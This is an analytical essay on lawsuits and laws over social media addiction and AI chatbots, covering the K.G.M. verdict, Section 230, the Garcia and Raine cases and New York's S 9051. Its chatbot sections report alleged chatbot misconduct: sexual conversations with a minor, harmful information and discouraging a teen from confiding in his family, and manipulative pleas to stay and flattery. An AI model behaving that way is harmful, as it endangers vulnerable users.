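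*Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial* (Huamani and Ortutay) reports that the jurors deliberated for more than 40 hours over nine days. On the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for Meta, they found that the company was negligent in the "design or operation" of Instagram and that this was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. They reached the same conclusion about Meta's failure to warn users. The *Verdict Form* for YouTube records similar findings. Nobody asked the jury whether either app was a defective product, although Michigan Public describes the verdict that way.

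The evidence on warnings shows how a court can treat a user's own carelessness. Meta pointed out that K.G.M. had never read Instagram's terms of service. In the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Ruling on Submitted Matter* (2025), Kuhl replied that K.G.M. was asking for large, prominent warnings, not more text hidden in the terms. K.G.M.'s mother first heard of the dangers from a television programme, long after her daughter had started using the apps. She testified that she would never have given her daughter a phone if she had known. People easily overestimate in hindsight what they would have done, so her testimony is weak evidence that a warning would have worked.

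The jury awarded $3 million in compensatory damages, which make up for the harm. It added punitive damages after finding clear and convincing evidence that both companies had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud". The table combines the jury's 70/30 split with the punitive amounts reported in Mealey's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026).

| | Meta | YouTube | Total |
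|---|---|---|---|
| Share of responsibility | 70% | 30% | 100% |
| Compensatory damages | $2.1 million | $0.9 million | $3 million |
| Punitive damages | $2.1 million | $0.9 million | $3 million |
| Total | $4.2 million | $1.8 million | $6 million |

Meta's share of the award equals about eleven minutes of its 2025 revenue. But thousands of similar claims are pending, and if 2,400 of them produced the same $6 million award, the total would be $14.4 billion.

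The 70/30 split covers only Meta and YouTube. The *Verdict Form* on damages didn't let jurors assign a share of responsibility to K.G.M., her family, or TikTok and Snap, which had settled before the trial. The split therefore doesn't show how much of her illness the jurors blamed on the apps, or that they thought her family blameless. California juries often consider the injured person's share, and the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. VF-401. Negligence* (2025) provides a form for such cases. If a jury using that approach had valued the harm at $3 million and put 20% of the fault on the user, she would have received $2.4 million in compensation.

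In June Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict. She found substantial evidence that the companies' design features had harmed K.G.M. "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared", according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*. Huamani's (2026) *YouTube appeals verdict, argues it isn’t a social media platform* reports that both companies filed notices of appeal in July. A higher court could still reverse the result.

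### What one verdict can't prove

Suppose an app raises the share of teenagers with depression from 20% to 24% among those who use it. Of every 24 users with depression, 4 would have it because of the app. A jury that knew nothing else about a depressed user should reject her claim, because the odds are five to one that the app wasn't responsible. Evidence about her can change those odds, for example if her symptoms began after she started using the app and eased whenever she stopped. But a correct verdict in her case wouldn't show whether the app had harmed anyone else, or how many.

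K.G.M. also wasn't a random user, since her case was a bellwether, a test case meant to help both sides estimate what the other claims are worth. The next plaintiff, a 15-year-old boy from Florida, withdrew his claims against Meta in July 2026, days before his trial. He had settled with YouTube, TikTok and Snap but received nothing from Meta, according to The Next Web's *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*. In August a 15-year-old girl who had settled with TikTok dropped her case seven weeks before trial, without payment from Meta, Google or Snap (The Next Web, *New Jersey teen drops claims against Meta, Google, and Snap*).

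Meta pointed to the girl's earlier mental illness, while her lawyer said she wanted to get on with her life. We can't tell from either withdrawal whether the claim was sound, because teenagers in these cases must answer hostile questions about their mental health, and some would give up a good claim to avoid that.

Settlements are no more informative. Meta settled with another teenage plaintiff at the end of October, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). On 2 November, Snap became the last company to settle a case brought by two teenagers, according to CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial*. After the first withdrawal, legal observers told the Daily Journal that the early outcomes revealed more about litigation strategy than about the thousands of pending claims.

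### New Mexico's claim about a whole population

New Mexico's attorney general tried to prove harm to the whole state. The case began with consumer protection law, which let the state seek penalties for misleading statements without proving that Instagram had made any particular child ill. The day before the K.G.M. verdict, a jury found that Meta had broken that law 75,000 times and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, or $375 million in total. Jurors had to estimate how many under-18s would have stayed off the platform if Meta had properly informed them of its risks. For comparison, Instagram averaged about 180,000 monthly users aged 13 to 17 in the state between 2018 and 2024.

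In August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid decided a further claim, for public nuisance, which means unreasonable interference with a right shared by the whole public. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) uses an analogy Meta had proposed, in which a court may order a factory to stop polluting but shouldn't demolish it or stop it from making its goods. Biedscheid compared the content on Meta's platforms to the goods, and psychological harm and sexual exploitation to the pollution, which spread to schools, hospitals and the police. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million and add safeguards, including warnings and restrictions on its AI chatbots. Meta said it would appeal, according to PBS.

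In a nuisance claim, the company has no individual user to blame, so Meta pointed to other causes. Biedscheid accepted many of them. He found that abuse, violence and poor neighbourhoods put the state's children at risk, that other platforms shared responsibility, and that criminals used Snapchat more than any other platform for sextortion. But under New Mexico's standard instruction, a cause need only be "a significant link" to the harm, and he held that Meta must remedy its own contribution.

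His finding about the population is less secure than his account of Meta's conduct. An expert for the state, Zachary Ward, estimated that one in ten New Mexicans aged 11 to 17 had a mental health concern that they wouldn't have had without social media. Estimates like this use an attributable fraction. In its simplest form it is:

share of cases due to exposure = p × (R − 1) ÷ (1 + p × (R − 1))

Here p is the share of teenagers exposed and R is their risk divided by everyone else's. The state's survey found that high-school students who used social media more than once an hour were 36% more likely to have symptoms of depression, so R is 1.36. If half of students used it that much, heavy use would account for 0.18 ÷ 1.18, or about 15%, of cases under the formula. But that assumes social media caused the entire difference. If it caused only a third of the difference, R would be 1.12 and the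 result would be about 6%.

Ward's analysis was more careful than this, because he adjusted for other influences recorded in the survey and reviewed stronger studies. But adjustment can't remove influences that the survey missed, and the Facebook deactivation experiment showed how wrong survey estimates can be. Meta's experts testified that research had not definitively established that social media causes mental illness. Biedscheid thought their approach too restrictive and preferred to weigh all the evidence together. A civil court can reasonably do that, because it must decide which side is more likely to be right and can't wait ten years for better experiments. The judgment doesn't settle the scientific dispute, since scientists can wait for that evidence.

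### Does Section 230 protect a feed's design?

Section 230, part of a 1996 federal law, generally stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what other people post. K.G.M.'s lawyers therefore blamed features such as infinite scroll and autoplay rather than particular posts. After the trial, Meta argued that she had been addicted to other people's content, not the platform (Varona, 2026, *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*).

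Companies that oppose design rules argue that design and content can't be separated in this way, and Mike Masnick, who edits Techdirt, agrees. Kuhl replied to this argument that content can be necessary for an injury without being its only cause. If infinite scroll drives a child to keep watching harmful videos, she reasoned, the company may still be liable for the scroll feature.

Whether that reply works depends on the injury. A girl who stays up until three loses the same sleep whether she watches cooking videos or gossip, so the app's design seems to explain the harm better than the content does. Distress about her appearance depends much more on what the pictures show. But Meta supplied the beauty filters itself, so it can't say that everything K.G.M. saw was other people's work.

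Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, argued in *Why Section 230 Is Better Than the First Amendment* (2019) that much of the law's value lies in ending weak cases early and cheaply. A small forum that would win a two-year trial may go bankrupt before the verdict.

On 10 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) that Section 230 is a defence to liability and doesn't give companies a right to avoid trial altogether. Meta therefore couldn't immediately appeal the trial judge's decision to let most of the claims proceed. The three appeals judges didn't decide whether Section 230 covers those claims. Two weeks later, Meta settled with the states and accepted limits on teenagers' use. The settlement ended a trial at which its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was due to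 testify, according to the Associated Press's *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026).

EFF, a digital rights group, warns that the appeals ruling will burden every service that hosts other people's speech, and that some will delete lawful posts to avoid being sued. The privacy group EPIC, which had backed the plaintiffs, supports the ruling. Its *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) stresses that companies can still appeal at the end of the case. They can also ask a trial judge to dismiss claims at the start, and the judge in the federal litigation found that Section 230 barred claims about some features. The ruling does the most harm when a trial judge wrongly refuses to dismiss claims, because a small service must then pay for a trial before it can appeal.

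### Garcia and the status of a chatbot's words

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the companion app Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She alleged that he had become deeply attached to one of the app's characters, that the character had sexual conversations with him, and that the company had offered the app to children without adequate safeguards. She also sued Google, which had licensed the company's technology and hired its founders.

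The company argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output. In May 2025, in the Florida ruling that drew on Justice Barrett's opinion, Judge Anne Conway refused to accept this at such an early stage because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. But she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech, so it could have raised the argument again later.

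Conway also allowed Garcia's product claims to proceed where they concerned the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, but not where they concerned ideas or expressions in the conversations. This distinction is easy to apply to a missing age check but much harder to apply to a chatbot that agrees with everything a distressed child writes, because the alleged defect is in the chatbot's replies.

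Judges assume a plaintiff's factual claims are true when deciding whether to dismiss a case, so Conway made no finding about what caused Sewell's death. In January 2026, before any jury heard the evidence, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms.

### Raine and the broken terms of use

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in California in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide that April. They say he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to confide in it, and that it gave him harmful information and discouraged him from letting his family see his distress. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but that nobody intervened.

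OpenAI denied responsibility in the answer it filed in November 2025. It argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT, because the terms of use forbade under-18s to use it without a parent's consent and forbade anyone to use it for self-harm or to get around its safeguards. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help, and he had been having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. The company also blamed other people for failing to respond to signs of his distress. The Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that when Adam used ChatGPT, it had acted as OpenAI programmed it to.

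The defence based on the terms of service is the weakest of these. California generally lets minors cancel contracts, and few teenagers read the terms anyway. In a product case, misuse is a complete defence only if it was so extraordinary that the company couldn't reasonably have foreseen it, and a distressed teenager confiding in a chatbot that is always available is unlikely to meet that test.

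OpenAI's arguments about causation are more serious. If Adam would have died without ChatGPT, the company didn't cause his death, however badly it behaved. American courts have traditionally treated suicide as a separate act that breaks the chain of causation, though they make exceptions. The Raines would have to overcome this obstacle, which K.G.M. never faced. ChatGPT's repeated advice to seek help counts in OpenAI's favour, but less so if it also encouraged Adam in the same conversations, as the Raines allege.

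### The states' suits against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the states also allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide rules.

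These are allegations, and the number of states making them is not evidence that they are true. Their focus on what OpenAI told the public resembles New Mexico's first claim against Meta. If the states can win penalties for misleading statements, they may not have to prove what caused any one death. The main evidence would then be what OpenAI promised and what its staff knew at the time.

### Where the chatbot cases differ

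The clearest difference between chatbots and social media is the companies' control over the words. Section 230 is a poor fit for replies that a company's own model writes, and Character Technologies defended itself on free-speech grounds instead. It could still argue that users share responsibility for the words, but that argument is stronger when an adult writes a cruel character and asks it to stay cruel than when a child opens one that a stranger made.

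Foreseeability depends on what a company knew at the time. New Mexico showed the court a Meta presentation from August 2022 reporting that 18.3% of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week behaved in ways associated with problematic use. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, but this was after Adam Raine's death, so it doesn't prove what the company knew while he was using ChatGPT. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. In a case about later events, the company would struggle to argue that such conversations were unforeseeable.

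Chatbot companies may also have more direct evidence that a particular user is in danger. Meta could see how long K.G.M. spent on Instagram and what she posted, but would have had to infer her state of mind, whereas a person in distress may tell a chatbot directly. If the Raines are right about the 377 messages, OpenAI's software had detected the problem. A jury would still have to decide what a reasonable company does next. Alerting a parent could save a child's life, but it could also expose a child to an abusive parent or teach teenagers to hide their thoughts. Ending a harmful line of conversation and offering the user a person to contact carries less risk, so a company would have less excuse for failing to do that.

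Users and parents had some power in all three cases, though less than the companies sometimes imply. K.G.M.'s mother could have refused her a phone, but said nobody had warned her. Garcia says she took away her son's phone, and he found it again. The Raines could have asked what their son was discussing with ChatGPT, but OpenAI introduced parental controls only in September 2025, five months after he died.

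California law judges a child by what a reasonably careful child of the same age would have done, which limits how much blame a company can place on a 14-year-old. An adult who spent weeks getting around a chatbot's safeguards would probably bear a larger share of the blame. If the company knew that repeated attempts often worked and did nothing about it, a jury could still make it pay the rest of the damages.

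## Do the same remedies fit AI chatbots and assistants?

A lawsuit can make a company pay after its product has hurt someone. Since 2025, American states have also passed laws meant to prevent chatbots from doing harm, and many of their ideas come from the fight over social media. These ideas suit a 14-year-old using a companion app fairly well, but they suit an office worker using an assistant badly. Lawmakers struggle to treat the two cases differently because a general assistant can act as a companion if a user asks it to.

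### Reminders, dashboards and parental controls

OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT voluntarily, but two states now require similar reminders. New York's AI companion law took effect in November 2025. According to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State* (2025), companies must interrupt people who use an AI companion for long periods and refer anyone who expresses suicidal thoughts to a crisis centre. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, also requires crisis measures. When a company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that they should take a break and that the chatbot isn't human.

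Participants in the 2025 trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI used ChatGPT for about five minutes a day, so hardly any of them would have seen a reminder that appears after three hours. The reminder would reach the heaviest users, who are also the people to worry about, but a similar prompt on TikTok, shown after one hour, barely reduced teenagers' use. The six-second wait in the Danish trial cut use by more than a third. A state could require a similar pause before a companion app opens, and measure whether it works better than a reminder.

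In *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026), the ethicists Voinea, Register and colleagues propose that chatbots should show people how often and how long they talk, as phones already do for screen time. The total is informative for a companion app, but for an assistant it combines an afternoon of spreadsheets with a late-night conversation about a divorce. A dashboard that separated the two would be more useful, but to build it the company would have to sort people's private conversations by subject.

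Parental controls depend on parents using them. Since September 2025, parents have been able to link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT won't work, turn off its memory, and receive an alert if OpenAI's systems detect signs of serious distress, but they can't read the chats. Character.AI sends parents a weekly summary of how much time their child spends on it and which characters they talk to. The teenager has to enter the parent's email address first, which a teenager who is hiding a relationship with a chatbot is unlikely to do.

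The CHATBOT Act, a bill that senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced in April 2026, would let parents set time limits, adjust privacy settings and turn off rewards and notifications. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) calls the bill flawed but welcomes its emphasis on parents, because families differ. Ambrose wrote the report for ITIF, a Washington think tank that has received funding from large technology companies. In an EFF post, *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, Mullin (2026) objects that the bill would make families more alike.

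Ambrose would rather have Congress require a "child flag" in the software of phones and computers. A parent could switch it on when setting up a device, and apps with age-restricted material would have to check for the flag and block the child from seeing that material. Parents would have one setting to manage instead of a dozen, and adults would not have to prove their age. But the flag is optional, and few parents have used Snapchat's optional controls. Asking parents about the flag while they set up a new phone should reach more of them, though it would miss a child who uses an old family laptop.

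### New York's twelve forbidden features

Lawmakers began by requiring notices and crisis referrals, and have since moved on to how chatbots talk.

| Measure | Main requirement | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | Notices during long use and a crisis protocol | In force since November 2025 |
| California's SB 243 | A crisis protocol, and extra duties to known minors | In force since January 2026 |
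| California's audit law | Published yearly assessments of risks to children, and independent audits | Signed in September 2026 |
| New York's S 9051 | No "unsafe features" for minors, or for anyone whose age the company hasn't checked | Signed in October 2026, due to start on 1 January 2027 |
| CHATBOT Act (federal bill) | Controls for parents | Introduced in April 2026 |
| GUARD Act (federal bill) | No AI companions for minors, and age checks for all chatbots | Approved by a Senate committee in April 2026 |

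California's new law, described in Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026), requires companies to publish their assessments, which should give outsiders information they lack. Governor Gavin Newsom also signed a law the same month against addictive social media features for under-16s.

China has considered going further for adults. In December 2025 its internet regulator published draft rules that would require companies to remind users after two hours of continuous use, let them leave easily, and watch for signs of emotional dependence. The rules would also bar companies from designing products to replace people's social lives, which addresses the central complaint about companions. But a company can detect dependence only by analysing intimate conversations, and that is worrying for any government to require.

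New York's S 9051, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, is the most detailed attempt so far. The text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), lists twelve features that a company may not offer to minors. A chatbot may not suggest that it is human or has feelings, claim a personal or professional relationship with the user, give personal opinions, make emotional appeals, flatter, or ask unprompted questions about the user's emotions. The list also covers sexual material, self-harm and encouraging a child to keep secrets. The state's attorney general can add more features and seek up to $25,000 per violation.

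A company may offer the forbidden features only if it has checked the user's age and the user isn't a "covered minor", which the law defines as someone the company actually knows is under 18. Companies therefore can't avoid the rule by never asking. Everyone else, including any adult who declines the check, must get the restricted version. A user's word is enough only if they say they are a minor. Companies must offer at least one way to check age that either doesn't need government identification or lets the user stay anonymous to the company, and they must delete the information immediately afterwards.

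The farewell experiment described earlier gives some idea of what the law would change. A companion that tells a 14-year-old "Please don't leave, I need you!" would break at least two of the law's rules. The line "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" kept people chatting about twice as long, and a chatbot could probably still use a version that only offers more information. The law restricts engagement optimisation only where it overrides the chatbot's safety guardrails, so it does more to limit emotional attachment than time spent chatting.

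One of the twelve rules could backfire. It bars a chatbot from using personal or health information that a minor gave it more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session. This makes it harder for a companion chatbot to keep its user attached. But if a girl tells an assistant on Monday that she has thought about suicide, then opens a new chat on Tuesday and asks about medicines, a safe reply depends on what she said on Monday, and the rule appears to forbid using it. The attorney general would be unlikely to sue over a reply that protected her, but a cautious company might erase the information anyway.

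Companies also complain that they can't tell what the law forbids. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection non-profit, asked "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins", as Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. Violations could be expensive. Suppose 100,000 teenagers in New York each get 20 replies a day from an assistant, and one reply in 1,000 includes a personal opinion. That makes 2,000 forbidden replies a day, and if a court counted each as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $50 million a day. The law doesn't specify how to count violations, so a court could instead count the feature only once. It could also impose far less than the maximum.

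### When a design rule amounts to a ban

S 9051 is written as a design rule, because a company can still offer minors a chatbot without the forbidden features. It would work roughly that way for ChatGPT, which can explain photosynthesis without expressing feelings or opinions. But a companion app sells the relationship itself, so the same law would leave Character.AI with little to offer a 14-year-old. Newsom had a similar worry about the stricter California bill in 2025, and vetoed it partly because it might unintentionally have kept minors from using conversational AI at all.

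Whether an assistant complies with the law depends on how well developers can control its manner. Kirk and colleagues made a chatbot much colder without worsening its users' mental health, which suggests that companies could offer teenagers a less warm assistant without making them unhappy. But the study covered adults, and New York's rules apply "at any point" in a conversation, so complying with them requires more reliable control than a general change of tone does.

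The GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors outright. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 22–0, according to Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school. The bill would also make it a crime for a company's chatbot to engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or to solicit them to harm themselves or others, according to the Office of Senator Hawley's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). Josh Hawley, its sponsor, calls its approach "very modest" because companies could still offer children chatbots for learning and leisure, according to IAPP's *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate*. But all chatbots would have to verify users' ages, so an adult who wants help with a tax form would have to pass an age check meant to keep children away from AI companions.

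The bill is one of several. The SAFE KIDS Act, which Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced in June, responds partly to children's reliance on chatbots for emotional support (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026). Another bill, from July, would require safeguards for parents and forbid romantic conversations with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

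Despite agreement on the aim, Congress hasn't passed a law. In June the House passed a package on children's online safety by 267 votes to 117, but without the duty of care that senators consider essential (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). That duty would require companies to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that a Senate committee then advanced four proposals, covering chatbots as well as addictive design, and that several senators call the House package "toothless". In late October Levy wrote that Congress was still doing little to regulate AI and that President Trump had warned the states not to regulate it either.

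Character.AI restricted minors' use of its chatbots without waiting for Congress to act. In October 2025, a year after Megan Garcia sued it over her son's death, the company announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters. It first capped their chats at two hours a day, then lowered the cap, and ended the chats in late November. Teenagers could still make videos and interactive stories. Under-18s made up less than a tenth of its users, according to its chief executive, so the company gave up much less than Instagram would by doing the same.

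The number of minors who left the chats can't show whether they were better off. Some may have gone back to friends or hobbies. Others could have claimed to be 18, joined a rival app, or asked a general assistant to play the same character, perhaps with weaker safeguards. To find out, researchers could compare users who were 17 when the company closed the chats to minors with those who had just turned 18, since the two groups are otherwise much alike, and ask how each spent its time afterward. They would need to find people who had left the app and count those who had lied about their age.

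### When is an assistant a companion?

Voinea and colleagues describe a 28-year-old woman, known as Ayrin, who told ChatGPT to be her boyfriend. She called it Leo and asked it to be "dominant, possessive, and protective" as well as sweet. ChatGPT is a general assistant, but Ayrin used it as a companion. Most British adults who seek company or comfort from AI use general assistants, as she did.

A legislature can define AI companions by their purpose, as New York's 2025 law does. The law covers systems designed to simulate a lasting human relationship by remembering the user, asking about feelings and talking about personal matters. This excludes homework tools, but a company whose assistant does all these things can argue that it was designed for something else.

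California's SB 243 instead covers chatbots that are capable of meeting a user's social needs and keeping up a relationship over many conversations, with exceptions such as customer service. An assistant with a good memory can do both, so on many readings the law would cover ChatGPT, whether or not a given user treats it as a friend.

S 9051 avoids the problem by covering nearly all chatbots and restricting their behaviour. It defines a "covered AI companion" as any generative AI system that converses in ordinary language and adapts to what the user writes. The name is misleading, and many news reports wrongly describe the law as applying only to companion chatbots. An earlier version used the same definition for an "advanced chatbot". Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a blog's close reading of the law, notes that no court or regulator has yet decided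 whether it covers general-purpose chatbots, but the wording plainly favours including them.

The exemptions are narrow. Customer service bots and tools for research or technical help are exempt only if they can't talk about anything else. A business's internal systems are exempt without that condition. According to Citizen Portal, members asked about household devices during the Assembly's debate, and the sponsor warned that products that add generative conversation could come under the law.

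Restricting behaviour is the most sensible of these approaches, because the restrictions apply wherever the harm occurs. If Ayrin were 15, her conversations with Leo would break several of New York's rules, while a 15-year-old's chemistry questions would break none. The drawback is that every chatbot company has to take every rule into account, even if no one forms a romantic attachment to its products.

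### How companies argue over the line

The Business Council, New York's main business lobby, objected in its memo *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that the bill would cover tutoring programs, language apps, shopping assistants and coding tools, none of which pose the dangers of a companion chatbot. It argued that a tutoring program that told a pupil "I think you did a great job on that answer" would be giving a personal opinion, which the bill forbids. Children from poorer families, who may use such tools instead of a private tutor, would lose the most if companies withdrew them.

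The council was right about some details. The bill it attacked would have stopped chatbots from calling themselves "I" and let users sue for punitive damages, and the final law does neither. But the council exaggerated when it claimed the bill would "effectively ban minors" from essential tools. A tutoring chatbot can tell a pupil that an answer is correct and complete without expressing an opinion of its own. Flattery makes a tutor worse, because a pupil needs to know which answers are wrong.

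The council wanted lawmakers to give the 2025 companion law time to work, and to use its narrower definition. That definition would leave most general assistants outside the rules, even when people use them for comfort. Companies have made similar efforts in other states. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies are trying to write the rules to exempt some of their key products.

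Both industry and campaign groups lobby. Senator Kristen Gonzalez developed the New York bill with the attorney general's office and Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns for children's safety online, according to a New York State Senate announcement. The group's founder, Jim Steyer, called it "the strongest kids' AI safety bill in the country", but his own organisation helped develop it. Such a group has no product to protect, but it also doesn't have to make an assistant that follows the rules.

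### Three users

The table applies the conditions for leaving a choice to the individual to three imagined people.

| Condition | A 14-year-old with a companion | A lonely adult with a companion | An office worker with an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent adult | No, so a parent has to decide | Yes | Yes |
| Knows the product | The parent rarely sees the chats | Partly, but the company can change it overnight | Partly, though its mistakes can be hard to spot |
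| Acts on considered preferences | Often doubtful | Varies a great deal | Usually |
| Can leave | Yes, without losing touch with friends | May lose the only one who listens | Can switch products, but perhaps not give up AI |
| Bears the harm | Mostly, with the family | Mostly | Often shares it with clients and colleagues |

The 14-year-old's parents are in a better position than the parents of a child who wants Instagram. They can refuse a companion app without cutting their child off from classmates, who don't arrange anything there. So one of the best arguments for a social media ban, that only a law can free a whole class at once, doesn't apply to companion apps. A ban on companions would also do less harm, since a child who loses one keeps every human friend. The main problem is that parents can't refuse an app they don't know about, and a private conversation leaves no public profile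 for an aunt or a teacher to notice.

This favours restrictions that apply unless a parent lifts them. For users under 18, companies should switch off romance, pleas to stay and claims to have feelings, and an age limit is reasonable for apps that sell little else. The limit would hurt some children, such as a gay 14-year-old in a hostile home who may have no one else to talk to. An assistant without those features that can listen, answer questions and suggest a helpline would replace part of what that child loses.

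The lonely adult might be a 70-year-old widower who talks to a companion chatbot every evening. Nobody should take it away from him, because he is competent, it gives him an hour of real relief, and the trials so far have found small average effects on wellbeing. Unlike a student who stays on Instagram because her classmates do, his difficulty is only with the product, so a rule can help him without affecting anyone else's use.

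Adults who have come to depend on a companion chatbot need protection from the company's power over it. The grief of Replika's users showed that even a well-meant change can hurt. A design rule for adults could require plain farewells, notice before a character changes, and a way for users to take their saved conversations to another service. Moving those conversations could prolong the attachment, but it would also let users leave a company that treated them badly. Beyond these protections, adults should decide for themselves how much time they spend with a chatbot.

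Most of the social media remedies make little sense for the office worker. A daily limit would stop her in the middle of a report, and the New York law exempts a business's internal systems. Her employer often decides whether she uses an assistant, and if colleagues with one finish twice as much work, she can't easily give it up. "Personal responsibility" therefore describes her position poorly, even if she isn't addicted.

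That looks like the trap in which students stay on TikTok because others do. But many of the students would be better off if everyone left TikTok, and few outsiders would lose anything, whereas clients would lose the faster work if every office gave up AI. The worker's main risks are losing skills she still needs and passing on mistakes she hasn't noticed. An employer can reduce both by having people do some work unaided and check what the assistant writes. She mainly needs accuracy from the developer, and flattery is a fault in her assistant too.

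### Why a chatbot maker is responsible for more than a novelist

After Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in 1774, people reported more suicides among young men, who seemed to have identified with its hero. Few would hold Goethe responsible for these deaths. Companies that make companion chatbots might say that they also supply fiction, and that users are responsible for what they do with it.

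Voinea and colleagues accept that chatbots are a kind of fiction. They draw on the philosopher Kendall Walton, who compares readers with children playing make-believe. A child who uses a cup as a stethoscope isn't deceived, and neither is a reader who weeps for a character. Ayrin told an interviewer that she didn't believe Leo was real, "but the effects that he has on my life are real". On this view, most people who love a chatbot aren't deluded but can still be deeply affected.

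The argument assumes only that people are responsible for harm that a reasonably careful person in their place could have foreseen and done something to prevent. Goethe could do little after publication except revise the next edition. Game makers can do more. Riot Games, which runs *League of Legends*, analyses players' behaviour to find abuse and intervenes when it finds any. A chatbot company can follow individual conversations as they happen, detect a pattern such as replies that encourage self-harm, and change the product for everyone.

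The result is surprising because the chatbot company has the least control over the words. Goethe chose every sentence of *Werther*, while no one at OpenAI wrote what Leo said. Voinea and colleagues answer that a company can foresee the kind of harm without predicting the particular sentence. They add that companies deliberately blur the line between fiction and life. Unlike a novel, which ends, a companion chatbot writes in what looks like an ordinary messaging app, remembers earlier conversations, and may tell the user "I missed you so much when you didn't write".

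This seems to weaken Bambauer's comparison with comic books. A comic book publisher in 1954 couldn't see which children were frightened or change their copies in response. Social media companies can do something close to both, so the argument distinguishes both chatbots and TikTok from the older products that caused panics, but not from each other. That supports extending the precedent.

If responsibility grows with a company's ability to monitor users, a company can reduce its responsibility by not monitoring them, or protect itself by reading all their conversations. Voinea and colleagues limit the incentive to avoid monitoring by holding companies responsible for risks they could foresee from the design alone. They say less about the incentive to read everything, and a lonely person might reasonably prefer a companion that nobody monitors. Developers who release a model for anyone to download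 are a harder case. After release, they have little more control over it than Goethe had over his published novel, so on this argument they should take their greatest care beforehand.

The argument also doesn't show that a chatbot caused any particular death, which a court would still have to decide.

The fiction account raises a doubt about the notices that several laws require. If users already know that a companion isn't human, a reminder every three hours tells most of them nothing new. Voinea and colleagues still favour reminders, because a long conversation can make people lose sight of what they know. That is plausible for a child or someone in a crisis. Ayrin, however, probably doesn't need the reminder. A companion that doesn't try to prolong the conversation when she says goodnight would help her more.

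### Did waiting cost a decade?

Those who want quick action on chatbots say that governments acted too slowly on social media. Facebook opened in 2004, and no jury found a platform liable for addicting a user until March 2026. Senator Richard Blumenthal argued to the committee that approved the GUARD Act that social media had shown companies can't regulate themselves. "I'm done with 'trust us,'" he said (Office of Senator Blumenthal). When New York's AI companion law took effect, Governor Hochul spoke of teenagers turning to AI for friendship in a time of loneliness and said "we cannot afford to delay action" (WSHU (2025)).

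The history of social media supports part of this. Companies knew things about their products that the public learned only from lawsuits and leaks, after a generation had grown up using them. But years of waiting didn't produce proof, because hardly anyone ran trials with children. Lawmakers can avoid repeating this with chatbots if they act early and require companies to share data and test changes. California's assessments and audits are a start.

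Ambrose draws the opposite lesson, and could rightly argue that acting early doesn't help if the remedy is bad. The ITIF report lists the remedies to avoid: age checks for all users, content restrictions, time limits, warning labels and bans for minors.

 

The report argues that legislators are reusing rules that already failed on social media, and that these rules cut children off from the benefits without addressing the risks. It also warns that nearly 100 state chatbot bills could impose conflicting duties on companies.

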